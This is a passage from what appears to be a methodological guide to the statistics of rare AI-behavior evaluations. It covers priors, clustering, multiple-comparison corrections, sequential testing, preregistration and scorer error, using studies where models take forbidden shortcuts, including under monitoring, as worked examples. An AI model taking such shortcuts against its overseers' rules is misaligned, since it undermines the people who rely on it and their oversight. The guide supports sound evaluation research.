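| Events in the cluster | Correlation 0.5 (d = 1) | Correlation 0.05 (d = 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 1 of 3 | 26% | 8.9% |
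| 15 of 100 | 14.9% | 13.4% |

When a cluster has one shortcut in three trials, its observed rate is 33%. Pooling moves that estimate most of the way to the overall average if clusters usually have similar rates, and much less if their rates usually differ. With 100 trials, the estimate depends mostly on the cluster's own data in both cases.

### When most of the cells are zero

*Instrumental Choices* recorded 86 shortcuts across 560 conditions with three trials each, so at least 474 conditions had none. These conditions provide very little information about their underlying rates. The probability of seeing no shortcuts in three trials is 99.7% if the rate is 0.1%, and 86% if it is 5%. These two rates are far apart on the log-odds scale, but the data barely distinguish them, so the statistical model's estimates for these conditions depend largely on its assumptions about how conditions vary.

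In a Bayesian analysis, those assumptions include the priors, and priors that work well for exam-style tests can be badly wrong for rare behaviors. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to AI tests. Its worked examples give μ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the prior's weight on rates between 12% and 88%. With this prior, one event in 100 trials of a test with one condition would give a best estimate of about 4%, four times the observed rate.

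The same examples use priors that put the difference in log-odds between domains at only about 0.1, the difference between 5% and 5.5%. The prior that Bowyer and colleagues chose errs in the opposite direction, giving an intraclass correlation of 0.05 or less a probability of about one in 180 million. Neither group designed its examples for rare behaviors, and Luettgau and colleagues advise checking whether the priors predict sensible data. But a safety researcher who copied either group's priors without that check could get a result determined mostly by the prior.

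For a behavior expected in a few percent of trials, a prior for μ centered on −4 with a standard deviation of 1.5 would be more suitable, because it puts 95% of its weight on rates between 0.1% and 26%. The prior for the differences between scenarios should allow values well above 1. The researcher should refit the model with at least one wider and one narrower prior and report all the results. If these differ substantially, the data are too sparse for the model.

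Converting μ back into a percentage gives the rate of a typical condition, which can be far below the average rate needed to forecast how often the behavior will occur. If log-odds vary between conditions with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical condition has a rate of 1.8% but the average rate is 4.4%, because a few conditions with high rates contribute most of the events.

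### What the models gain and what they cost

Luettgau and colleagues claim that hierarchical models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods become unreliable. Partial pooling does make estimates more stable, but when the behavior is rare, a cell with 20 trials will often have no events, and its estimate is stable because it comes mainly from the other cells and the prior. Luettgau and colleagues also claim that fitting everything in one model removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons, which is only partly true.

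In one of the paper's examples, the overall score depends on a choice that is easy to miss, which is how to weight the domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives 78%, while the hierarchical model weights the two domains equally and puts overall performance about halfway between them. The paper describes the pooled figure as an overestimate, but it is the correct average for someone whose questions come in the same proportions as the test's. Researchers face the same choice when a safety benchmark has unequal numbers of trials per scenario, because they can weight either the trials or the scenarios equally.

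Their rule for comparing models is less convincing. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A very small experiment can easily meet that condition. One event in 20 trials has a Wilson interval from 0.9% to 23.6%, which contains the interval for 50 events in 1,000 trials. The first model's underlying rate could still be three times the second's. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance is safer.

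Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that hierarchical models estimated generalized accuracy correctly and more precisely than simpler methods. According to NIST's summary, the extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. These benchmarks provide much more data than most safety experiments, so the gain in precision may not carry over to an experiment with seven scenarios and a few dozen events.

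The statistical models can show differences that an average hides. In the NIST analysis, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about formal logic. The table questions varied more in difficulty than the logic questions, and the language models tended to get the same table question right or wrong every time. Their repeated answers to the same logic question were less consistent.

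The costs are mostly in checking. Bayesian software explores the possible parameter values with several random walks, called chains, and the results are meaningful only if the chains agree. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains and look for three things:

- a statistic called R-hat, which compares the chains, very close to 1
- few or no "divergences", the software's warnings that it could not explore part of the range properly
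- an effective number of samples of at least 4,000

These checks show that the computer solved the stated statistical model, but that model may still be wrong. For example, if a handful of wordings are dangerous and hundreds are harmless, their risks may not follow a bell curve on any scale.

Non-Bayesian versions avoid choosing priors but can fail without warning. Mandujano Reyes fitted one to simulated yes-or-no data with weak clustering, and the software estimated the differences between clusters as exactly zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression with no clustering. In later simulations with stronger clustering, the direct formula gave standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones. Comparing a model's result with the formula's is a quick way to catch this failure.

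### Choosing a method

The number of clusters is only half of the decision, because a rare behavior may appear in very few of them. If a team tests 100 paraphrases and all the events come from one, 37% of bootstrap samples will leave that paraphrase out and show no events. The interval will then start at zero, and its upper end will depend on a single wording. The boundaries below are rough:

| Situation | Method |
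|---|---|
| The claim covers only the tested prompts and scenarios | An interval for independent trials, or the slightly narrower one for fixed prompts |
| One to five clusters | Results for each cluster, with a correlation borrowed from an earlier study if a wider claim is essential |
| Six to 20 clusters, events in most of them | Cluster averages with the *t* correction, and the leave-one-out range |
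| More than 20 clusters, events in many of them | Cluster bootstrap or clustered standard error, with the *t* correction below about 50 |
| More than 20 clusters, events in only a few | Wilson's interval with the effective number of trials, or a hierarchical model fitted with several priors |
| No events | Clopper-Pearson limit for the tested conditions, and the same formula applied to clusters for a wider claim |

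A hierarchical model is most useful when prompts, scenarios and models all vary, or when some cells have many more trials than others. For a single rate over one set of paraphrases, the simpler methods are easier to check and usually lose little. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, and anyone can calculate the clustered standard error in a spreadsheet from the counts for each cluster.

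## Correct for many comparisons and for choices made after seeing the data

The ten models in *Instrumental Choices* form 45 pairs. If all ten had the same underlying rate and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, an average of 2.25 pairs would differ significantly by chance. A reader who saw only those pairs could not tell that the differences arose by chance. False positives also become more likely when researchers try several prompts, check the results repeatedly while trials are still running, or choose an analysis after seeing the counts.

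### How false positives accumulate

A single test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive when the two rates are equal. With *k* independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 30% for seven tests and 90% for 45.

The 45 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. A model that gets an unusually high count by luck will differ from several others, so false positives tend to come in groups. For ten models with equal true rates and many trials each, the probability of at least one significant pair is about 63%. Mandujano Reyes found the same pattern with four simulated models. The formula for independent comparisons gives 26% for the six pairs, but the simulation gave 19%.

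This probability is the family-wise error rate, and the "family" is the set of tests it covers. Some corrections instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If researchers declare 20 differences significant with a false discovery rate of 5%, they should expect about one to be a false positive. That rate is an average over many repetitions, so any particular set of results could contain more.

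### Which tests belong to a family

Researchers can weaken any correction by counting fewer tests, so the choice of family (the set of tests corrected together) matters as much as the choice of method. Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose that a correction is necessary if, and only if, researchers emphasize some results because of their small p-values. Under this rule, the family is the whole set from which they picked those results.

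In one of their examples, a company tests three doses of a drug and finds a significant effect only at the third. If the company then markets the third dose, it has picked that dose because of its p-value, so all three tests belong to the family and need correction, even if the company argues that each dose is a separate question. It would not need to correct if it simply published the three p-values and drew no conclusion from any one of them.

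A correction for multiple comparisons should also count the tests left out of the final report. *evalci* compares nine models on a knowledge test with 14,042 questions and reports only the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 possible pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant, including one of 1.3 points. Correcting for only eight comparisons would have been too lenient, because the scores determined which pairs were adjacent.

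### Seven planned contrasts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their benchmark with seven comparisons. Five compare a changed variant with the baseline, A, and two compare changed variants with each other. They report counts for the baseline (4 of 210) and for the variant with a blocked official procedure (37 of 210), and percentage-point differences for most of the rest.

One event in 210 trials is 0.48 points, so the published differences convert back into counts. Vague policy wording (C) added 4.8 points, or ten events, for a total of 14. Permission to use the shortcut (F) added 6.2 points, for a total of 17. Critical stakes (D) left the count at four, and existential framing (E) then lowered it to three. Making the permitted shortcut useless (G) cut F's count by 7.6 points, to one. These seven variants account for 80 of the 86 cases, which leaves six for the monitored variant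 (B).

The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test because corrections depend on very small p-values, where the score test's normal approximation is least reliable.

| Contrast | Events, of 210 each | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| H against A: official procedure blocked | 37 and 4 | 0.00000003 |
| G against F: permitted shortcut made useless | 1 and 17 | 0.00011 |
| F against A: shortcut permitted | 17 and 4 | 0.0059 |
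| C against A: vague policy wording | 14 and 4 | 0.027 |
| B against A: monitoring | 6 and 4 | 0.75 |
| D against A: critical stakes | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| E against D: existential framing | 3 and 4 | 1 |

Without a correction, four contrasts are significant at the 5% level.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each one. With seven tests the threshold is 0.0071, and the contrasts for H, G and F pass. The method works because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the seven separate chances. This is true even if the tests aren't independent, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, describe the method as implicitly assuming independence.

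**Holm.** This method gives the same guarantee with less strict thresholds:

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Everything before it is significant.

The divisor can shrink because, if the smallest p-value belongs to a real difference, at most six of the tests can still produce a false positive. The three smallest p-values are below their thresholds of 0.0071, 0.0083 and 0.0100. The fourth, 0.027, is above its threshold of 0.0125, so the procedure stops with the same three contrasts. Holm's method never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's, so it is the better choice for p-values. Bonferroni is still useful for intervals, since it only requires a 99.3% interval for each of the seven differences instead of a 95% one.

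**Benjamini-Hochberg.** This method controls the false discovery rate:

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
2. Compare the *i*-th smallest with i × 0.05/7.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold. That one and all the smaller ones are significant.

The fourth p-value, 0.0274, is just below its threshold of 4 × 0.05/7, or 0.0286, so the contrast for vague wording passes. The fifth p-value is far above its threshold.

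Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For Benjamini-Hochberg, *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language-model preferences, gives the formula

adjusted p(i) = the smallest value of M × p(j)/j over all j ≥ i

where *M* is the number of tests and p(j) is the *j*-th smallest p-value. For the four contrasts with the smallest p-values, the adjusted figures are:

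| Contrast | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H against A | 0.00000003 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |
| G against F | 0.00011 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| F against A | 0.0059 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| C against A | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.048 |

The verdict on vague wording depends on the method, so a researcher who chose the method after seeing this table could pick either result. Benjamini-Hochberg also assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. That is doubtful for these seven, because an unusually high count for F would raise the apparent effects of both permission and usefulness. A stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, allows for any kind of dependence by multiplying the adjusted p-values by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/7, or 2.59. With that version, the contrast for vague wording is not significant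 (adjusted p = 0.12), and the other three still are.

The uncorrected 95% Newcombe interval for the effect of vague wording runs from 0.8 to 9.1 points. The effect is therefore worth testing in a new experiment with a single planned comparison, but this result is not yet enough to rely on.

### What the shared tasks and baseline do to these p-values

Fisher's test treats the 210 trials in each variant as independent, but all eight variants use the same seven tasks and ten models. The p-values are therefore probably somewhat too large for claims about these tasks and models, and too small for claims about workplace tasks in general.

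The wider claim is hard to support with only seven tasks. Even if blocking the official procedure raised the rate in every task, the direction-only test used for the Gemini gap would give a p-value of 0.016, above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0071. Getting below that threshold would take at least nine tasks, all with differences in the same direction.

The five comparisons also share the same baseline, so chance error in its rate affects all of them. If the baseline had produced eight events instead of four, the comparisons for permission and for vague wording would both have missed significance even without a correction, while the one for the blocked procedure would have remained significant by a wide margin. When many comparisons depend on one condition, it makes sense to give that condition more trials than the others.

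### What a correction costs

For all 45 pairs of models, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011. In the formula for the number of trials, this replaces 1.96 with 3.26. Since the number of trials grows with the square of the sum of the two *z* values, the increase for 80% power is about

(3.26 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.1

Distinguishing 5% from 10% then takes about 930 independent trials per model instead of 435. For ten models at 18 cents a trial, the total cost rises from about $780 to $1,700. If the team keeps to 435 trials, the power for each pair falls from 80% to 32%.

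Beyond that, the number of trials needed grows slowly as tests are added. A correction for 1,000 tests would multiply the number of trials by about three. Running fewer tests helps a little. Comparing nine models with one reference model takes nine tests instead of 45, which lowers the multiplier to about 1.7.

More elaborate corrections recover some of the lost power. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated eleven ways of handling multiple p-values in AI tests. The Romano-Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests are related, performed best with at least 30 test items. But it could produce too many false positives when yes-or-no data were very lopsided, so Arawjo advises against it if any group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. That rules it out for most rare behaviors, including the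 one in *Instrumental Choices*, where two models had no observations of the rarer outcome.

In those cases Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's that uses logic instead of resampling. If two models differ, some other pairs must differ too, because a third model can't be equal to both. With ten models, at most 36 of the remaining 44 pairs can be equal, so Shaffer's second threshold is 0.05/36, while Holm's is 0.05/44.

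### The argument over whether to correct

Some statisticians, most famously the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, think researchers shouldn't correct for multiple comparisons at all. Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, lists the rule that researchers should always correct as one of the misconceptions. *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*, a guide to research with health records, summarizes two arguments against correction. Every correction that removes false positives also hides some real effects. Correction also starts from a "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains everything, an odd assumption for a science that looks for regularities in nature.

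Correction does cause studies to miss more real effects, as the drop from 80% to 32% power shows. The complaint about the universal null is fair when a study compares ten models from seven companies, because nobody believes they all take shortcuts at exactly the same rate. It is not fair when a team tests whether the date in a scenario or the name of a tag changes the rate, because most of the true effects are probably close to zero and most of the "significant" results will be noise.

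Medical researchers have argued over a closely related design, in which several treatments share one control group. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* reports the opposing views. Some argue that separate trials of the same treatments would need no correction, so combining them to use fewer controls shouldn't be penalized. Others think a correction is necessary for several doses of one drug but not for unrelated drugs. The variants in *Instrumental Choices* look more like unrelated drugs, since the effects of monitoring and of a blocked procedure are separate questions. A reader interested only in whether monitoring matters can reasonably use that one contrast uncorrected. But a correction is needed when a reader picks out the significant results from all seven contrasts to learn which circumstances matter, because that is selecting after seeing the data.

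A common compromise is to correct planned tests and leave exploratory ones uncorrected, provided that the report labels them as exploratory. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that others argue almost the reverse, that unplanned tests need correction most because a researcher might have tried any number of them. The rule Hoffmann and colleagues propose avoids this dispute because it depends on how the researcher uses a result, not on when they thought of the test.

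Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, attribute the disagreement to the consequences of each kind of mistake. In safety work, these consequences differ sharply depending on the purpose of the test. A team screening 200 prompts for signs of sabotage should correct lightly or not at all, because a false alarm does little harm if the team can rerun the suspicious prompts, while missing a real sign could do a great deal. A team that announces that one of 20 safeguards works should control the family-wise error rate and then repeat the test, because a false positive might put a useless safeguard into service.

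### Does shrinkage replace the correction?

Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers who fit a hierarchical model usually don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. The model's partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, so fewer differences look large, whereas a Bonferroni correction widens the intervals.

Their algebra shows how much protection this gives. Suppose each group's estimate has sampling variance s², and the true values vary between groups with variance t². Partial pooling multiplies the *z* value for any pair by

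1/√(1 + s²/t²)

For models with rates near 5% and 168 trials each, *s* is about 1.7 percentage points. If the true rates also have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the factor is 0.71, and a pair must differ by 2.77 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as significant. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold is 2.07 standard errors. The Bonferroni threshold is 3.26 in both cases. The hierarchical model's threshold is higher when the groups are similar, which is when false positives are the main danger, and lower when they clearly differ.

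Gelman and colleagues tested this on simulated results from eight schools, which make 28 pairs. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. The test favored the hierarchical model because the simulated effects came from the same kind of bell curve that the model assumed.

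The protection against false positives comes from the pooling. Luettgau and colleagues credit it to estimating all the parameters simultaneously in one statistical model, but a regression with a separate, unpooled rate for each of ten language models also does this, and its 45 comparisons produce as many false positives as 45 separate tests. When most groups have no events, the prior largely determines how strong the pooling is, and so how strict the comparisons are.

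Shrinkage also can't account for anything left out of the model. If a team tries 20 prompts and enters only the most alarming one, the model can't pool it with the other 19. Gelman and colleagues themselves accept a correction in such a case. A study of about 2,000 people reported that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. The researcher compared the top category of attractiveness with the other four combined, which was one of several possible ways to use the survey data. Gelman and colleagues count about 20 equally natural comparisons. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0025, so the result is not significant after correction.

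A hierarchical model is a good substitute for a correction when it includes everything the researchers tried, the groups are similar in kind, and there are enough events to estimate how much the groups differ. Most published tests of rare behaviors have too few events for that estimate.

### Rankings

Sorting models by rate in a chart encourages readers to make all 45 comparisons by eye. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash ranks above Gemini 3.1 Pro by 29 events to 28. With uniform priors and independent trials, the probability that Flash has the higher true rate is about 56%.

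Larger gaps can also be uncertain. The highest rate among the other eight models was 6.5%, or 11 of 168 trials. Comparing that with Flash's 29 gives a score-test p-value of 0.0024, which looks convincing on its own but misses the threshold of 0.0011 for 45 pairs. The same 11 events differ significantly from the zeros of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with a Fisher p-value of 0.0008, though ten events would not have been enough. These p-values ignore differences between tasks, and accounting for them would make every comparison less certain. The researchers are right to say that their results don't establish every pairwise ranking.

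Mandujano Reyes's ranking of six older models had the same weakness. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without a correction, and three did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. One of those three differences was no longer significant under a different but equally defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

Grouping models that the data can't separate is better than ranking them in a strict order. Arawjo's software prints such groups as "rank bands". A table of rare-behavior rates would be more informative with the two Gemini models in the first band, the two models with zero rates in the last, and the others in a wide, overlapping middle than with ranks from one to ten.

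### The highest rate of many

The highest rate in a table is usually too high, for the same reason that the observed rate of the worst paraphrase is too high. If all 70 combinations of model and task in *Instrumental Choices* had an underlying rate of 5%, with 24 trials each, there would be an 88% chance that at least one combination showed four or more events (a rate of at least 17%) and a 34% chance that at least one showed five or more.

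The real table can't be explained this way, because Flash's 26 cases on two tasks mean that at least one of those combinations had 13 or more events in 24. But the calculation is still useful for reading the rest of the table, where an isolated count of three or four is unremarkable.

Claims about concentration need the same check. Three of the seven tasks account for 85% of the 86 shortcuts, and the researchers note that they chose those three after seeing the counts. If the shortcuts had fallen at random, with equal probability, across the seven tasks, the top three would have held about 53% of them on average. That makes 53% a fairer comparison for the 85% than three-sevenths (43%), which is the expected share for three tasks chosen in advance.

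Selection can also make a rate look too low. If a team writes 20 safety instructions that each leave a 3% rate of misbehavior, and tests each one 100 times, there is a 62% chance that at least one will show no misbehavior. The team might then announce that it has found the wording that works, and report an upper limit of 3% on its misbehavior rate without accounting for the other 19 instructions. Google DeepMind also made several attempts before arriving at its clarified prompt, but selection can't explain its result, because a prompt with a 3% rate would practically never produce 1,000 clean trials.

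The simplest remedy is again to run new trials of the winner and report only those. If that costs too much, researchers can divide the trials in half in advance, choose the winner with one half and estimate its rate with the other. If neither is possible, the report should at least state how many models, tasks or prompts the winner was chosen from.

### Adding trials until the result is significant

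Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials of each of two prompts and finds a p-value of 0.09. It is natural to run another 100 of each and test again. If the rule is to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, every look at the data is another chance of a false positive. For two equal rates and evenly spaced looks, the probability of a false positive is:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
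|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

The chance of a false positive grows more slowly with repeated looks than with independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier data. But it keeps growing, so a researcher who continued collecting data and testing indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference even if the two true rates were equal.

Statisticians call it optional stopping when a team decides whether to keep collecting data based on the counts so far. A team needs to correct for this if it stops because the counts look good, or if it runs a batch of 100, sees an event, finds something to fix in the setup and starts the count again. It needs no correction if it stops because its budget has run out, regardless of the counts. With an underlying rate of 1%, a single batch of 100 has no events 37% of the time, and at least one of three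 batches has no events 75% of the time.

Drug trials solved the problem decades ago by planning in advance when to look at the data. With Pocock's method, a team that plans five looks uses a p-value threshold of 0.016 at each, which keeps the total false-positive rate at 5%. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a threshold of about 0.000005 at the first of five looks and relaxes it to 0.041 at the last. O'Brien-Fleming is usually preferable because an experiment that runs to its planned end loses almost no statistical power. Both methods rely on a normal approximation, so a team that expects only a few events should check its plan by simulation.

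### Methods that allow a look after every trial

Researchers often check results as language-model trials come in. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, describes researchers who check after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials and decide whether to go on. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid when the decision to stop depends on the results. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the underlying rate, so the current interval is valid whenever the researcher stops.

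The paper builds a simple one by spreading the 5% chance of error over every possible stopping point. The interval after *n* trials gets a share of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 0.05 however long the experiment runs. With δ for the share, the interval is

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

After 1,000 trials, the formula gives a margin of plus or minus 9.5 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of a few percent. The formula has to work for every rate, including 50%, so it doesn't use the lower variance of rare events.

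Sequential tests designed for a particular low limit do far better. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses one kind, called an *e-process*, to decide when a model has given the same answer often enough to stop asking. The same idea can test whether a harmful behavior has a rate below 1%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each trial without the behavior, multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. After each trial with it, multiply by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
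3. If the score ever reaches 20, conclude that the rate is below 1%.

Each multiplier is the probability of the trial's outcome at a rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore check the score after every trial and stop at any time.

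If no events occur, the score reaches 20 after 373 trials, compared with 299 for an experiment whose size is fixed in advance. In exchange for the 74 extra trials, the researcher can continue after an event, which would have prevented the claim in the fixed experiment. Each event cancels the gain from about 200 clean trials. The 0.2% is a guess at the true rate, and a poor guess makes the test slower but not invalid. The researcher may change the guess during the experiment, provided that each new multiplier is set before the next trial.

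Other papers apply confidence sequences to language models with different stopping rules. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to a prompt until the interval for the violation rate is entirely above or below a chosen limit. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) stops a benchmark once the estimate is precise enough, to avoid running thousands of unnecessary questions. A fixed number of trials is still the simplest plan when trials cost 18 cents. Sequential methods are more attractive for long agent tasks, or when a dangerous result should halt the experiment early.

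### A preregistration with three p-values

The surest way to avoid making choices after seeing the data is to make and publish them beforehand. A preregistration for a rare-behavior experiment would specify the prompts, the scoring rule, the number of trials or the stopping rule, the reasons for excluding a trial, the statistical test, and the family of comparisons that any correction will cover. If researchers still depart from the plan, readers can see where.

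OpenAI did this for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). In that study, researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies within past user conversations and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Their first hypothesis (H1) was that these forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate stays the same as the previous model's. The second (H2) was that they would beat forecasts from an existing set of difficult prompts.

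The team filed its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The hypotheses and tests stayed the same. After looking, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had made the forecasts from difficult prompts worse than they should have been, and someone had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. An appendix gives the results for all three versions:

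| Version | Had the team seen the outcomes? | p-value for H1 | p-value for H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | No | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| April 20 forecasts | No | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | Yes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The test for H2 measured the difference in performance between the new forecast and the old kind in each of nine categories of misbehavior. If neither kind were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sign patterns. The p-value is the share of these patterns with an average difference at least as favorable as the observed one. The three p-values correspond to 69, 3 and 24 of the 512 patterns, so a few categories can change the result substantially.

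Williams and colleagues rightly say that the final result for H2 should not be described as confirmatory, even though its p-value of 0.047 is below 0.05. An earlier p-value of 0.006 came from forecasts fixed before anyone saw the outcomes, but it relied on a faulty comparison. The final p-value uses the correct comparison, but the team found the error only after seeing the outcomes, and people look harder for mistakes in some results than in others. Both corrections made the new method look worse, which is somewhat reassuring. The final p-value would also fail a Bonferroni correction for the two hypotheses, which would double it to 0.094.

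Without the record, a reader would have seen only a p-value of 0.047, with no reason to treat it differently from any other. The April update alone took the p-value from well above 0.05 to well below it. The update was a legitimate improvement to the method because the team made it without seeing the outcomes. If the team had made the same change a week later, readers could not have distinguished it from a search for significance.

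For its third hypothesis (H3), the team used a Bonferroni correction in a less familiar way, to limit what it might have missed. H3 was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT responses. The team assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that its auditing would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. It divided the 5% chance of error by ten, then calculated that a behavior with a rate of 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases in the sample, would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind, which supports H3 if both assumptions hold. The second assumption is harder to defend, because it requires the scorer to catch every kind of behavior that occurs at least ten times.

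## Allow for errors by the scorer

The intervals and tests so far treat every verdict by the scorer as correct, but a scorer can be wrong. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used 21 language models as scorers, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis. They gave about 52,000 verdicts on 2,482 test cases and raised 4,002 flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24 of those flags marked real failures.

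### How scorer errors change a rate

A scorer's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a trial showing the behavior. Its *specificity* is the probability that it does not flag a trial without the behavior. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

If the true rate is *p*, the scorer correctly flags a share p × sensitivity of all trials. It also wrongly flags some of the remaining 1 − p. Adding the two gives

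observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

When *p* is small, nearly all trials belong to the second group, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more flags than the behavior does. These are the results for a scorer with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 17% |
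| 0.5% | 1.4% | 69% |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 96% |

This scorer underestimates the rates of common behaviors and overestimates the rates of rare ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For this scorer, that is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or 9.1%.

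A low observed rate also limits how bad the scorer's specificity can be, because the rate includes false positives. In OpenAI's deployment forecasts, Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses for one misbehavior. The scorer therefore wrongly flagged at most about 1.7 per 100,000 of those responses, which is very good specificity. But we can't tell from this rate whether the few flagged responses were real cases.

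If a scorer flags nothing, it has produced no false positives, but it may have missed real cases. The upper limit on the true rate is the usual limit divided by the scorer's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches. BlueDot's limit of 3.0% for the clarified prompts would rise to 3.7% if the scoring program caught only 80% of interference.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

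p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false positives expected if no trial showed the behavior, and the denominator rescales the remainder. For an observed rate of 1.445%, the scorer in the table gives (0.01445 − 0.01)/0.89, which recovers the true 0.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails when the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate. The denominator is then zero, and the scorer's flags carry no information about the behavior.

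For rare behaviors, the more common failure is a negative estimate. If the same scorer flags 8 of 1,000 trials, the corrected rate is −0.2%. When the true rate is 0.5%, the estimate is negative in about 9% of experiments with 1,000 trials and 23% of those with 100. Software often replaces a negative estimate with zero, but a report shouldn't present that zero as a finding, because there were no more flags than false positives alone would produce. The useful result is the upper end of an interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) avoids negative estimates by fitting the true rate and both error rates together, with each restricted to a plausible range.

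### An interval that includes the scorer's uncertainty

Nobody knows a scorer's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a group of trials that both people and the scorer have judged. Lee and colleagues build an interval that allows for random variation in both the experiment and the calibration set.

Suppose a scorer flags 30 of 1,000 trials. In the calibration set, it caught 90 of 100 trials with the behavior and wrongly flagged 5 of 500 without it. The plain correction gives 2.2%. The interval takes four steps:

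1. Add imaginary observations to steady the small counts. The experiment gets 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged trials, and each part of the calibration set gets one right and one wrong verdict. The observed rate becomes 3.18%, the sensitivity 91/102 (89.2%) and the specificity 496/502 (98.8%).
2. Apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to these adjusted figures, which gives 2.25%.
3. Calculate the standard error, where *o* is the adjusted observed rate, *n* is the adjusted number of trials (1,003.84), and m₀ and m₁ are the adjusted numbers of calibration trials without and with the behavior (502 and 102):

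   √(o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result is 0.83 percentage points.
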